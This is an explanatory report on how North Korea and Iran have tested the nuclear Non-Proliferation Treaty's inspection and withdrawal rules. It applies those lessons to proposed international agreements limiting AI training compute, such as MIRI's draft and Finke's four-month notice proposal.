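# North Korea and Iran as nuclear holdouts, and what they show about AI agreements

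## The nuclear treaty, the two countries and AI agreements

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons. It took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and has since built a nuclear arsenal. Iran has been a member from the start, but it enriched uranium to a level close to weapons grade. Since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it has kept international inspectors away from them. Both countries are holdouts, meaning states that never join an agreement, leave it, or remain members but refuse to let others check their compliance.

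Some researchers, and at times the heads of AI companies, have proposed an agreement for artificial intelligence comparable to the nuclear treaty. States would limit how powerful an AI system anyone may develop and check that everyone complies. No such agreement exists, but those drafting one borrow heavily from the nuclear treaty, so the history of its two most troublesome cases, North Korea and Iran, bears on whether an AI agreement could hold.

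### The NPT bargain

The treaty has two classes of member. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, and they promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help others build them. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspection of its nuclear material to verify this. In exchange, the states without weapons keep an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear technology, and the five undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

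Two parts of this exchange have caused lasting disputes. The first is disarmament. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have cut their stockpiles since the Cold War, while China has enlarged its own. None of the five has come close to giving up its weapons, and other members complain about this at the conferences that review the treaty every five years. The second is enrichment, which makes uranium usable as fuel or, if taken further, as bomb material. The treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under inspection, and Iran has based its case on this for more than twenty years.

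### Inspectors without a power to punish

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body founded in 1957, before the treaty, checks compliance. Its safeguards resemble an audit. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. This method is good at showing whether declared material is still where the state said it was, but poor at finding undeclared material. For example, after the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq, an NPT member under regular inspection, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they used to visit.

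The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state may accept or decline. A state that accepts it must report on far more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge manufacturing, and must admit inspectors at short notice to places where it has declared no nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. North Korea never signed one. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, and applied it voluntarily during two periods that ended in 2006 and 2021.

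When the IAEA's board of 35 states finds a breach, it can only demand a remedy, cut off technical help and refer the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members, which are also the five states the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, can veto them. A holdout therefore needs only one of the five as its patron (a major power that shields it with vetoes, trade or supplies) to escape the heaviest penalties.

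Iran's case went through this procedure again in the autumn of 2026. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in twenty years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In October Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, went before the Council and asked for immediate access, which he called "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By 13 November inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites, according to a confidential IAEA report covered in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Six days later, at the next board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let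 inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

### Enrichment and the measure of one bomb

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, nowadays mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant passes it through many of them in series. Reactor fuel needs about 4% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%.

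Uranium enriched to 60%, the highest level at which Iran built up a stockpile, is much more than two thirds of the way to the roughly 90% typically used in a bomb. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and enrichment removes the uranium-238. About 24 of the 140 remain at 4% enrichment, and less than one remains at 60%. By then, about 99% of the work is done on the standard measure of enrichment effort.

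The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the rough amount of material needed for one bomb: 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, which forms inside reactors and which North Korea used first. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. About 42 kg of that uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235 (25 ÷ 0.6), so Iran would have material for about ten weapons if it enriched the whole stock further. Some physicists think a practised weapons team could use a good deal less per bomb.

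Breakout time is the estimated time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, given its uranium stock and centrifuges. It doesn't include building a working warhead, which would take at least some months longer. American negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to keep breakout time at a year or more. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

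Nobody outside Iran can now work out a figure with confidence, because neither the uranium stock nor the enrichment machinery is known. The estimate of 440.9 kg dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and is not a current inventory, as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) warns. Inspectors cannot verify that stock or a further 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium, according to Bloomberg's account of the November report in The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but the condition of one at Isfahan is unknown. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the attacks prevented an inspection planned for the next day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Libnanews.

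In November, Grossi said the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. This means the agency does not know whether any was diverted. It is not evidence that Iran has moved anything towards a bomb, which Iran has always denied seeking.

### The two countries from 1985 to November 2026

The entries for 2026 rest largely on press accounts of IAEA documents, some of them confidential.

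| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 1985 | North Korea | Joins the NPT |
| 1987 | Iran | Buys centrifuge designs and parts on the black market |
| 1992 | North Korea | Admits IAEA inspectors, who find signs of undeclared plutonium |
| Mar 1993 | North Korea | Gives notice of withdrawal from the NPT, then suspends it in June |
| Oct 1994 | North Korea | Agrees with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants |
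| Aug 2002 | Iran | An exile group reveals secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak |
| Jan 2003 | North Korea | Announces its withdrawal from the NPT |
| Feb 2006 | Iran | The IAEA board votes to report Iran to the Security Council |
| Oct 2006 | North Korea | Carries out its first nuclear test |
| Dec 2006 | Iran | The Security Council imposes its first sanctions on the programme |
| Apr 2009 | North Korea | Expels the IAEA's inspectors |
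| July 2015 | Iran | Accepts limits on enrichment in a deal with six powers |
| Sept 2017 | North Korea | Carries out its sixth test, the largest to that date |
| May 2018 | Iran | The United States leaves the 2015 deal |
| Feb 2019 | North Korea | A summit with the United States in Hanoi ends without a deal |
| Apr 2021 | Iran | Begins enriching uranium to 60% |
| Sept 2022 | North Korea | Adopts a law that calls its nuclear status irreversible |
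| June 2025 | Iran | Israel and the United States bomb its nuclear sites in a 12-day war |
| Sept 2025 | Iran | UN sanctions return after Britain, France and Germany invoke the 2015 deal's penalty clause |
| 28 Feb 2026 | Iran | A second war with Israel and the United States begins; heavy fighting winds down in April |
| Sept 2026 | Iran | The IAEA board refers Iran to the Security Council; inspectors visit the Bushehr power plant |
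| 13 Nov 2026 | Iran | The IAEA reports that it still cannot verify the enriched uranium |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Iran | Western states press for access at the IAEA board |

### Kinds of holdout

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan did so in 1998. Outside analysts believe Israel has nuclear weapons, which it neither confirms nor denies. IAEA inspectors see only the facilities these countries have agreed to open.

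North Korea signed the nuclear treaty, received Soviet nuclear help while it was a member, came under suspicion as soon as inspectors arrived, and then withdrew. Since 2009 outsiders have had to judge its programme from satellite images, seismic readings and intelligence.

Iran has stayed in the treaty. As of mid-November 2026, it was still disputing with the IAEA what its obligations require. The Business Times reports that Tehran made a legal argument that month that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack, an argument it would not need if it had left the treaty. Iran has not refused all inspections, since inspectors went to the Bushehr power plant in September. Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily, so the IAEA has a detailed baseline for Iran that it never had for Israel's weapons programme or North Korea's. That baseline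 loses value each month that nobody can update it.

An AI agreement could face all of these cases, and they call for different responses. A country that never signs has no duty to admit inspectors, while one that signs and later bars them has at least told the others what it owned when it signed.

### What an AI agreement would limit

Developers train the most capable AI models, called the frontier, by running enormous amounts of arithmetic over text, images and other data on thousands of specialised processors called AI chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Proposals for an agreement mostly limit training compute, although their supporters worry about capability. Capability is hard to predict before training and hard to measure afterwards, whereas an inspector can in principle count chips and work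 out how much arithmetic they could have done.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose staff think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably wipe out humanity if anyone built it with present methods. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

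The draft's upper threshold is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and by 2025 about thirty models had passed 10^25. The draft would therefore stop all training of new frontier models but let people keep using existing ones. The drafters chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

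The draft focuses on hardware because the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, member states would track new chips from the factory onwards and gather existing ones into monitored sites wherever a cluster exceeds the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s, about half a million dollars' worth in 2025. A cluster of that size can stay outside the system because an H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, so sixteen of them at full speed would need roughly two years to reach the forbidden 10^24. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, since a discovery that made training more efficient would let a small cluster do the work of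 a large one.

The governing body would start with two members, the United States and China, which would decide by consensus. A technical organisation under them would do much of what the IAEA does, and would also carry out short-notice "challenge" inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members could leave after twelve months' notice. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force against the facilities involved.

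That last provision reflects a judgement about holdouts that runs through the whole draft. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. They expect the two powers' influence to lead nearly every other state to join. They concede that the political will for any of this does not yet exist.

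### AI diplomacy at the end of November 2026

No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system may become. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit capability. In the United States, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it.

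Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in late September to hold a dialogue on AI between the United States and China, and the White House announced that it would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American text calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts, which agree on the content: an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

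The two presidents followed up at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

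A day later Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his statement in full. The understanding is oral, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

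The incident channel corresponds to an early step in MIRI's staged plan for an agreement, which includes a secure line between senior officials and advance notice of large training runs. The next step adds verifiable limits on training. The US and China have announced neither advance notice nor training limits, and they are moving further apart on chips. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

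On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 countries to agree at their summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four elements: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. They do not include a limit on training.

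### The nuclear comparison and its critics

Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke favourably of the idea the following month. MIRI has taken the comparison furthest. The first article of its draft agreement follows Article I of the NPT, and its plan for monitoring chips draws on the IAEA's cameras and the inspection rules of American and Soviet arms treaties.

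Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American scholars of military technology, argued in 2025 that non-proliferation is the wrong framework for AI. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon, and think rules that suit a bomb would fit it badly. Much of this is hard to dispute. Uranium has few uses, while the same AI chips can serve a hospital, a bank or a frontier laboratory. A trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, and MIRI admits that software is "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes".

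The defenders' best reply is that they propose to control chips, which, like centrifuges, are physical objects from a handful of suppliers. That reply holds for as long as frontier training needs thousands of chips. The IAEA's yardstick of 25 kg of uranium-235 will still apply in fifty years, because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. But a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model each year as algorithms and data improve. However an AI agreement was drafted, the officials in charge of it would have to keep lowering the limit and persuade every member to accept each new figure.

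## How a state leaves an agreement

Article X of the NPT allows any member to leave under certain conditions. Only North Korea has ever invoked it. Iran's parliament now has a bill to leave the treaty. People drafting AI agreements have had to decide what their own withdrawal terms should be.

### Article X

A state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events", related to the subject matter of the treaty, have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must notify every other member and the UN Security Council three months in advance, and its notice must describe the events.

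The leaving state judges for itself whether the events are extraordinary. A trade dispute would not qualify under the treaty's wording, since it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but no court or committee rules on this. The three months' notice gives other governments time to talk the state out of leaving or to prepare for its departure. Notifying the Security Council gives it a chance to consider sanctions, but Article X does not oblige the Council to act, and the leaving state does not need its consent.

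The drafters took most of this wording from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and added the requirements to notify the Security Council and give reasons. Governments that agreed in 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons could not be sure that their neighbours would do the same, and being able to leave made it easier to sign.

### North Korea's two notices

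North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993, after the IAEA had demanded access to two sites where it suspected undeclared nuclear waste. The IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider but threatened no penalty. American and North Korean diplomats then met in New York. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it for as long as the country considered necessary.

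Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, credits the suspension of North Korea's withdrawal to the Agreed Framework, the October 1994 deal that froze the country's plutonium plants. But the three-month notice period would have ended sixteen months before that deal, so the June 1993 announcement must have suspended the withdrawal.

Article X does not provide for suspending a notice. Under the general law of treaties a state may revoke a notice before it takes effect, but North Korea avoided the word "revoke". On 10 January 2003 it declared the suspension over and said its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of the notice period. It blamed hostile American policy and a recent IAEA resolution, and said it did not intend to make nuclear weapons. Critics replied that North Korea needed to give a new notice, which would have expired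 on 10 April.

The Council did not use either date to act. Its members discussed the matter on 9 April 2003, expressed concern and adopted no resolution. Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, counts thirteen years between the first report to the Council and its first legally binding action against North Korea, which came on 14 October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. He puts most of the blame on China, which feared that harsh sanctions would bring down the North Korean government, send refugees into China and leave a united Korea allied with the United States on its border.

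Governments have never settled whether North Korea is still legally a member of the NPT. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* puts the treaty's membership at 191, while the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the non proliferation treaty heading toward its twilight years* lists North Korea with India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan as the only states outside it. The UN has 193 member states, and the Holy See and Palestine have also joined the NPT, so five absentees would leave 190 members. The UN's total is right only if it includes North Korea. At NPT meetings since 2003, the officials in charge have held on to North Korea's nameplate so that nobody has to rule on the question.

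If North Korea is still a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), each of its nuclear tests broke the treaty and it must give the IAEA access to all its nuclear material. If it left in 2003, its only nuclear obligations are those the Security Council has imposed since 2006. The Council avoided the question in its October 2006 resolution, which demanded that North Korea retract its "announcement of withdrawal", a phrase that fits whether or not the withdrawal took effect. UN sanctions bind NPT members and non-members, so governments could punish North Korea without settling its status, and they have had little reason to reopen the question.

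### Leaving with what membership provided

Members of the NPT may buy reactors, fuel and training from abroad, and most accept inspections under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. That agreement lapses when a state leaves the treaty. Goldschmidt points out that a former member could then, without violating any treaty, build weapons using plants and material that inspectors once monitored.

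North Korea did roughly this. When it announced its withdrawal in 2003, it had about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage, which the IAEA had kept under seal during the freeze. It had already sent the inspectors home at the end of December 2002. It then extracted enough plutonium from the rods for several bombs. However, North Korea had built the reactor that produced the rods itself, using a published British design, so it did not exactly leave with foreign equipment. Membership gave it seventeen years in which other states treated its programme as a matter for inspectors and negotiators.

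Several governments have tried to close this gap. France and Germany made proposals in 2004, and Luxembourg submitted one for the European Union at the NPT's 2005 review conference. The EU proposal would have required anything a member had developed for peaceful purposes to stay peaceful, and under safeguards, after the member left. In 2009 the Security Council urged exporting countries, in Resolution 1887, to write a similar condition into their sales. The resolution is not binding and does not cover what a country makes for itself, so it would not have applied to North Korea's reactor. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, expects a country that leaves to accept new inspections or return what it bought. Goldschmidt considers this unrealistic, since a government that has just expelled the IAEA's inspectors is unlikely to admit anyone else's.

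Goldschmidt would rather have lasting safeguards in place before equipment is delivered. An older kind of safeguards agreement covers a single plant and stays in force whether or not the host country belongs to the NPT. Exporters could refuse to ship equipment for enrichment or plutonium extraction until the buyer had signed one. Goldschmidt would also have the UN Security Council require such agreements from any state that the IAEA finds in breach, and meet to consider sanctions if the state had not complied within 60 days. The IAEA found North Korea in breach almost a decade before it left the NPT, so such a rule would have given the Council time to act.

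The other main proposal, from Goldschmidt, is for the Council to adopt a standing resolution that treats any notice of withdrawal as a threat to international peace. The Council would then have to meet at once and decide what measures will apply on the day the withdrawal takes effect. The five permanent members would also declare that none of them intends to cast the only veto against sanctions in such a case. That declaration would not be binding, and Russia and China could still block sanctions together, but it would have put pressure on China in 2003, when its opposition mattered most.

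None of this has become law. Members have never amended the NPT. They adapt it at the review conferences, which work by consensus, so any member can block a text. Many states without nuclear weapons also resist new duties while the five nuclear powers keep their arsenals. The United Nations listed measures on withdrawal among the expected topics of the 2026 conference, but the conference ended in May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) traces the failure mainly to a paragraph on Iran's non-compliance, and adds that Russia also wanted to delete text on North Korea's weapons. Russia, China and Iran also blocked the conference president's fallback proposal, a procedural agreement on strengthening the review process. In Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*,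 the president calls the third failure "disastrous for this regime".

Agreements for single plants do not need consensus at a review conference, and negotiators had a chance to obtain them from Iran. In March 2014, during the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, Goldschmidt privately advised the US State Department to make Iran accept one for each of its facilities. The negotiators left this out of the deal, so the IAEA's right to inspect Iran's enrichment plants will lapse if Iran leaves the NPT.

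### Iran's withdrawal bill

On 20 September 2026 an Iranian lawmaker, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, told parliament that a bill to leave the NPT was with its presiding board, awaiting the speaker's approval for a debate. According to Iran's Mehr News, the bill had "triple-urgency" status, the fastest track. Haji Deligani said that after the attacks on Iran, membership brought the country nothing but harm. He also cited the IAEA board's decision that month to refer Iran to the Security Council. Nine days later, Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026) reported that a deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, had said parliament would consider the proposal.

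Pressure to leave the NPT grew in November. On the 12th the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose Iran's supreme leader, called for a review of defence doctrine and for the country to consider leaving, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы*. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate the next day, even though the US midterm elections seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for the time being. On the 23rd Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said the bills were ready and parliament would use urgent procedures to pass one as soon as the state decided to leave. In TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*, he stressed that this "must be" a decision at state level, so parliament will not take it alone.

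The foreign ministry said the same day that Iran had made no such decision. Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国* (2026) also reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had said Iran might leave if military action against it resumed. In the most recent statement, on 5 December, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the Doha Forum in Qatar that Iran remained a member, had not changed its nuclear doctrine and was not considering withdrawal, according to ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026). But he said that whether to change the doctrine was "a legitimate question" in Iran, and that the government was trying to answer it reasonably.

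Iranian officials say the bombing caused the debate. They say Iran had belonged to the NPT since 1970, met its obligations and accepted extensive inspections before two nuclear-armed states bombed its nuclear sites and assassinated its scientists. Araghchi complained that the whole world "just watched", and called an attack on a nuclear facility perhaps the greatest crime in international law. He also recalled that the former supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. An American and Israeli air strike killed Khamenei on 28 February.

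Part of this account is open to challenge, because IAEA inspectors found undeclared nuclear material in Iran in 2003 and Goldschmidt quotes the agency's complaints about years of concealment. But Araghchi is right that membership did not protect the programme, since the NPT does not oblige anyone to defend a member. The bombing of sites under IAEA inspection is also a better example of "extraordinary events" related to the treaty than anything North Korea cited.

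In October a journalist asked the foreign ministry's spokesman whether the government meant to use the bill as leverage against the IAEA, and he answered that the debate was "very serious" (Sputnik Iran, *بقائی*, 2026). The debate can be serious and the bill can still serve as leverage. Rezaei tied withdrawal to further attacks, and Araghchi told the Doha audience that he hoped for a negotiated solution under which Iran would stay in the treaty. *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (Ghanem, 2026) reported that Qatar was working with Pakistan to advance talks between Iran and the United States. The threat to withdraw is useful in such talks as long as Iran has not carried it out.

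If Iran left the NPT, it would also lose its argument that the treaty gives it the right to enrich uranium. Russia, one of its two patrons on the Security Council, does not want it to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Iran also could not claim, as North Korea did, that it had already served most of its notice period. It has never given notice, so it would have to wait the full three months, and the United States and Israel would know the date by which they had to strike.

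### Exit terms for an AI agreement

Scher and his MIRI co-authors copied the opening of Article X almost word for word into Article XV of their draft, including the phrases "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests", but the rest of their article is much stricter. A leaving state would have to hand over or destroy all its large AI chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment during its twelve months' notice, under the supervision of the agreement's technical body and governing council. The draft's provisions on sanctions and force would still apply to the state after it left.

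Scher and colleagues concede that these duties go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties. They want strict duties because they fear that one departure would set off a race, and they cite North Korea as a case where the penalties for leaving were too weak to matter.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from the opposite worry. He examined the exit clauses of arms-control and environmental treaties and found that they mostly regulate how a single state may leave, and that none names the conditions for ending the whole agreement. The table gives the notice periods in several of these treaties and in the two AI proposals. Finke's appendix gives six months for the NPT, but Article X sets three months.

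| Agreement | Notice | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years, no reason needed | Japan, which gave notice in 1934 |
| NPT, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | Nobody; Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has expired |
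| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 1 year, longer for a state at war | Nobody |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | 1 year, with surrender of large chip clusters | – |
| Finke's proposal, 2026 | 4 months | – |

Several of the departures were by great powers, which matters for AI because the United States and China own most of the hardware. Under the 2017 treaty, a member that is in an armed conflict when its withdrawal notice expires remains bound until the conflict ends. If the NPT had contained this rule, Iran could not have left during the fighting of spring 2026.

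Finke imagines an agreement among the NATO countries and China that limits training compute. A country outside the agreement, which had been far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The members need to be able to leave and resume development before the outsider catches up, so the notice they must give before leaving can be no longer than the outsider's construction time. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor) allows twelve months for construction, but one company finished a frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, which is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study he cites.

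His figure assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power, and that construction does not get faster. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. The agreement itself would run for five years, with an optional two-year extension, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limit.

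North Korea's case is a hard test for the four-month notice period, because the danger came from the state that left. A short notice period protects members from an outsider, while MIRI's long one protects the remaining members from the one leaving. No single length can serve both purposes well. If an AI agreement copied Article X and changed only the length, a member could also do what North Korea did, suspending its notice on the last day, as in 1993, and leaving ten years later with a day's warning. A sentence stating that a suspended notice lapses would prevent this.

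In North Korea's case, the length of the notice also mattered less than how other governments used the time. In 1993, three months were enough for talks to stop the withdrawal. After January 2003, the Security Council imposed no penalty in the 45 months before the first nuclear test, so an extra month of notice would hardly have made a difference.

For AI, the time after the notice expires could be much shorter. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours at full speed, and in a few days at realistic speeds. A member that kept its chips could break the limit within a week of leaving. Finke's estimate of four months for construction does not apply to such a state, because its data centres are already built. MIRI's condition that a state give up its chips before it leaves is therefore much more important than its other condition.

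This condition is also the harder one to enforce. Goldschmidt's objection to the Nuclear Suppliers Group applies here too, since a government that has decided to race for superintelligence will not ship its chips abroad during its last year as a member. If it refused, the other members could only respond with sanctions or force. Because giving notice would warn them, such a government might instead stay in the agreement and cheat. The condition would work better on a state that wanted to leave for other reasons, such as cost or a dispute over inspections, and was willing to prove it had no dangerous plans.

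### What a leaving state keeps

An AI agreement could repeat the NPT's weakness, because MIRI's draft also uses access to technology as a reward for joining. Only members could buy AI chips, so a country could join, stock up and leave. Scher and colleagues anticipated this. Their governing council could cap the number of chips made each year, partly to prevent this stockpiling, and they would restrict trade in chip-making equipment more tightly than trade in chips. They reason that a chip is usually obsolete within a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones for many years.

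Chips are the easiest thing to recover. Inspectors would know how many a member had registered and where they were, and could watch them being crushed or loaded onto ships. If nobody sold a departing state replacements, any chips it kept would lose their value within a few years, whereas plutonium is as useful in a bomb after fifty years as after one. But the state could still use the chips before then for a training run, which takes weeks.

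Scher and colleagues also describe ways to take a departing state's chips out of use without its help. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's large clusters to shut them down permanently. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that they run only while several countries keep renewing a licence. Or members could place their main data centres in third countries, which would confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. The draft requires none of these. Licences are the most promising because the chips would stop by default, whereas North Korea benefited for years from its opponents' need to agree on a punishment first.

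Existing chips do not have such locks, and Scher and colleagues accept that a chip's owner could probably get round today's remote controls. China is developing its own chip industry and could make chips without locks. Each side would also have to trust the other not to use the switch in an unrelated quarrel. Finke hopes that such systems will exist but plans for their absence. Without them, he writes, a great power would comply mainly to avoid damage to its reputation.

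Trained models cannot be recovered, because no inspector could prove that a state had deleted every copy. A state that kept a copy could improve it with far less computing than training a new one takes. MIRI's draft bans further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could do that much computing in about ten weeks at full speed. A state that left the agreement could therefore do this training in an office, even after surrendering every large data centre.

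How much that matters depends on how capable models are when the agreement starts. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were clearly capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that monitoring would become harder, and might become impossible, the longer capabilities grew before an agreement took effect. For the same reason, a country that left an agreement signed in 2030 would take a more dangerous model with it than one that left an agreement signed in 2026.

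A state that leaves an agreement keeps what its researchers have learned. Iran had no working enrichment plant at Natanz in November 2003. By early 2006, when the IAEA reported it to the Security Council, Iran could no longer be returned to that position, according to Goldschmidt. Researchers who have learned to train a frontier model would likewise still know how after their country had given up its chips. MIRI's limits on algorithm research would mean they had less of this knowledge when their country left. MIRI also mentions the International Science and Technology Center, which in the 1990s paid former Soviet weapons scientists to use their knowledge for peaceful work. A state that had just left an agreement in order to build superintelligence would be unlikely to let its researchers accept such an offer.

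## What inspections can and cannot detect

A state has to announce that it is leaving an agreement, but it can stay in and try to cheat unnoticed. Under the NPT, the IAEA is responsible for detecting cheating. Inspectors gather evidence, analysts compare it with what the state declared, the director general reports any mismatch to the board, and the board decides whether to tell the Security Council. The agency found that both North Korea and Iran had made incomplete declarations, but in each case the process later stalled.

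### North Korea's plutonium samples

The NPT gives a new member eighteen months to negotiate a safeguards agreement. North Korea joined in 1985 and signed its agreement in 1992, so for years no inspector saw its plutonium plant. In its first declaration, North Korea reported that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams.

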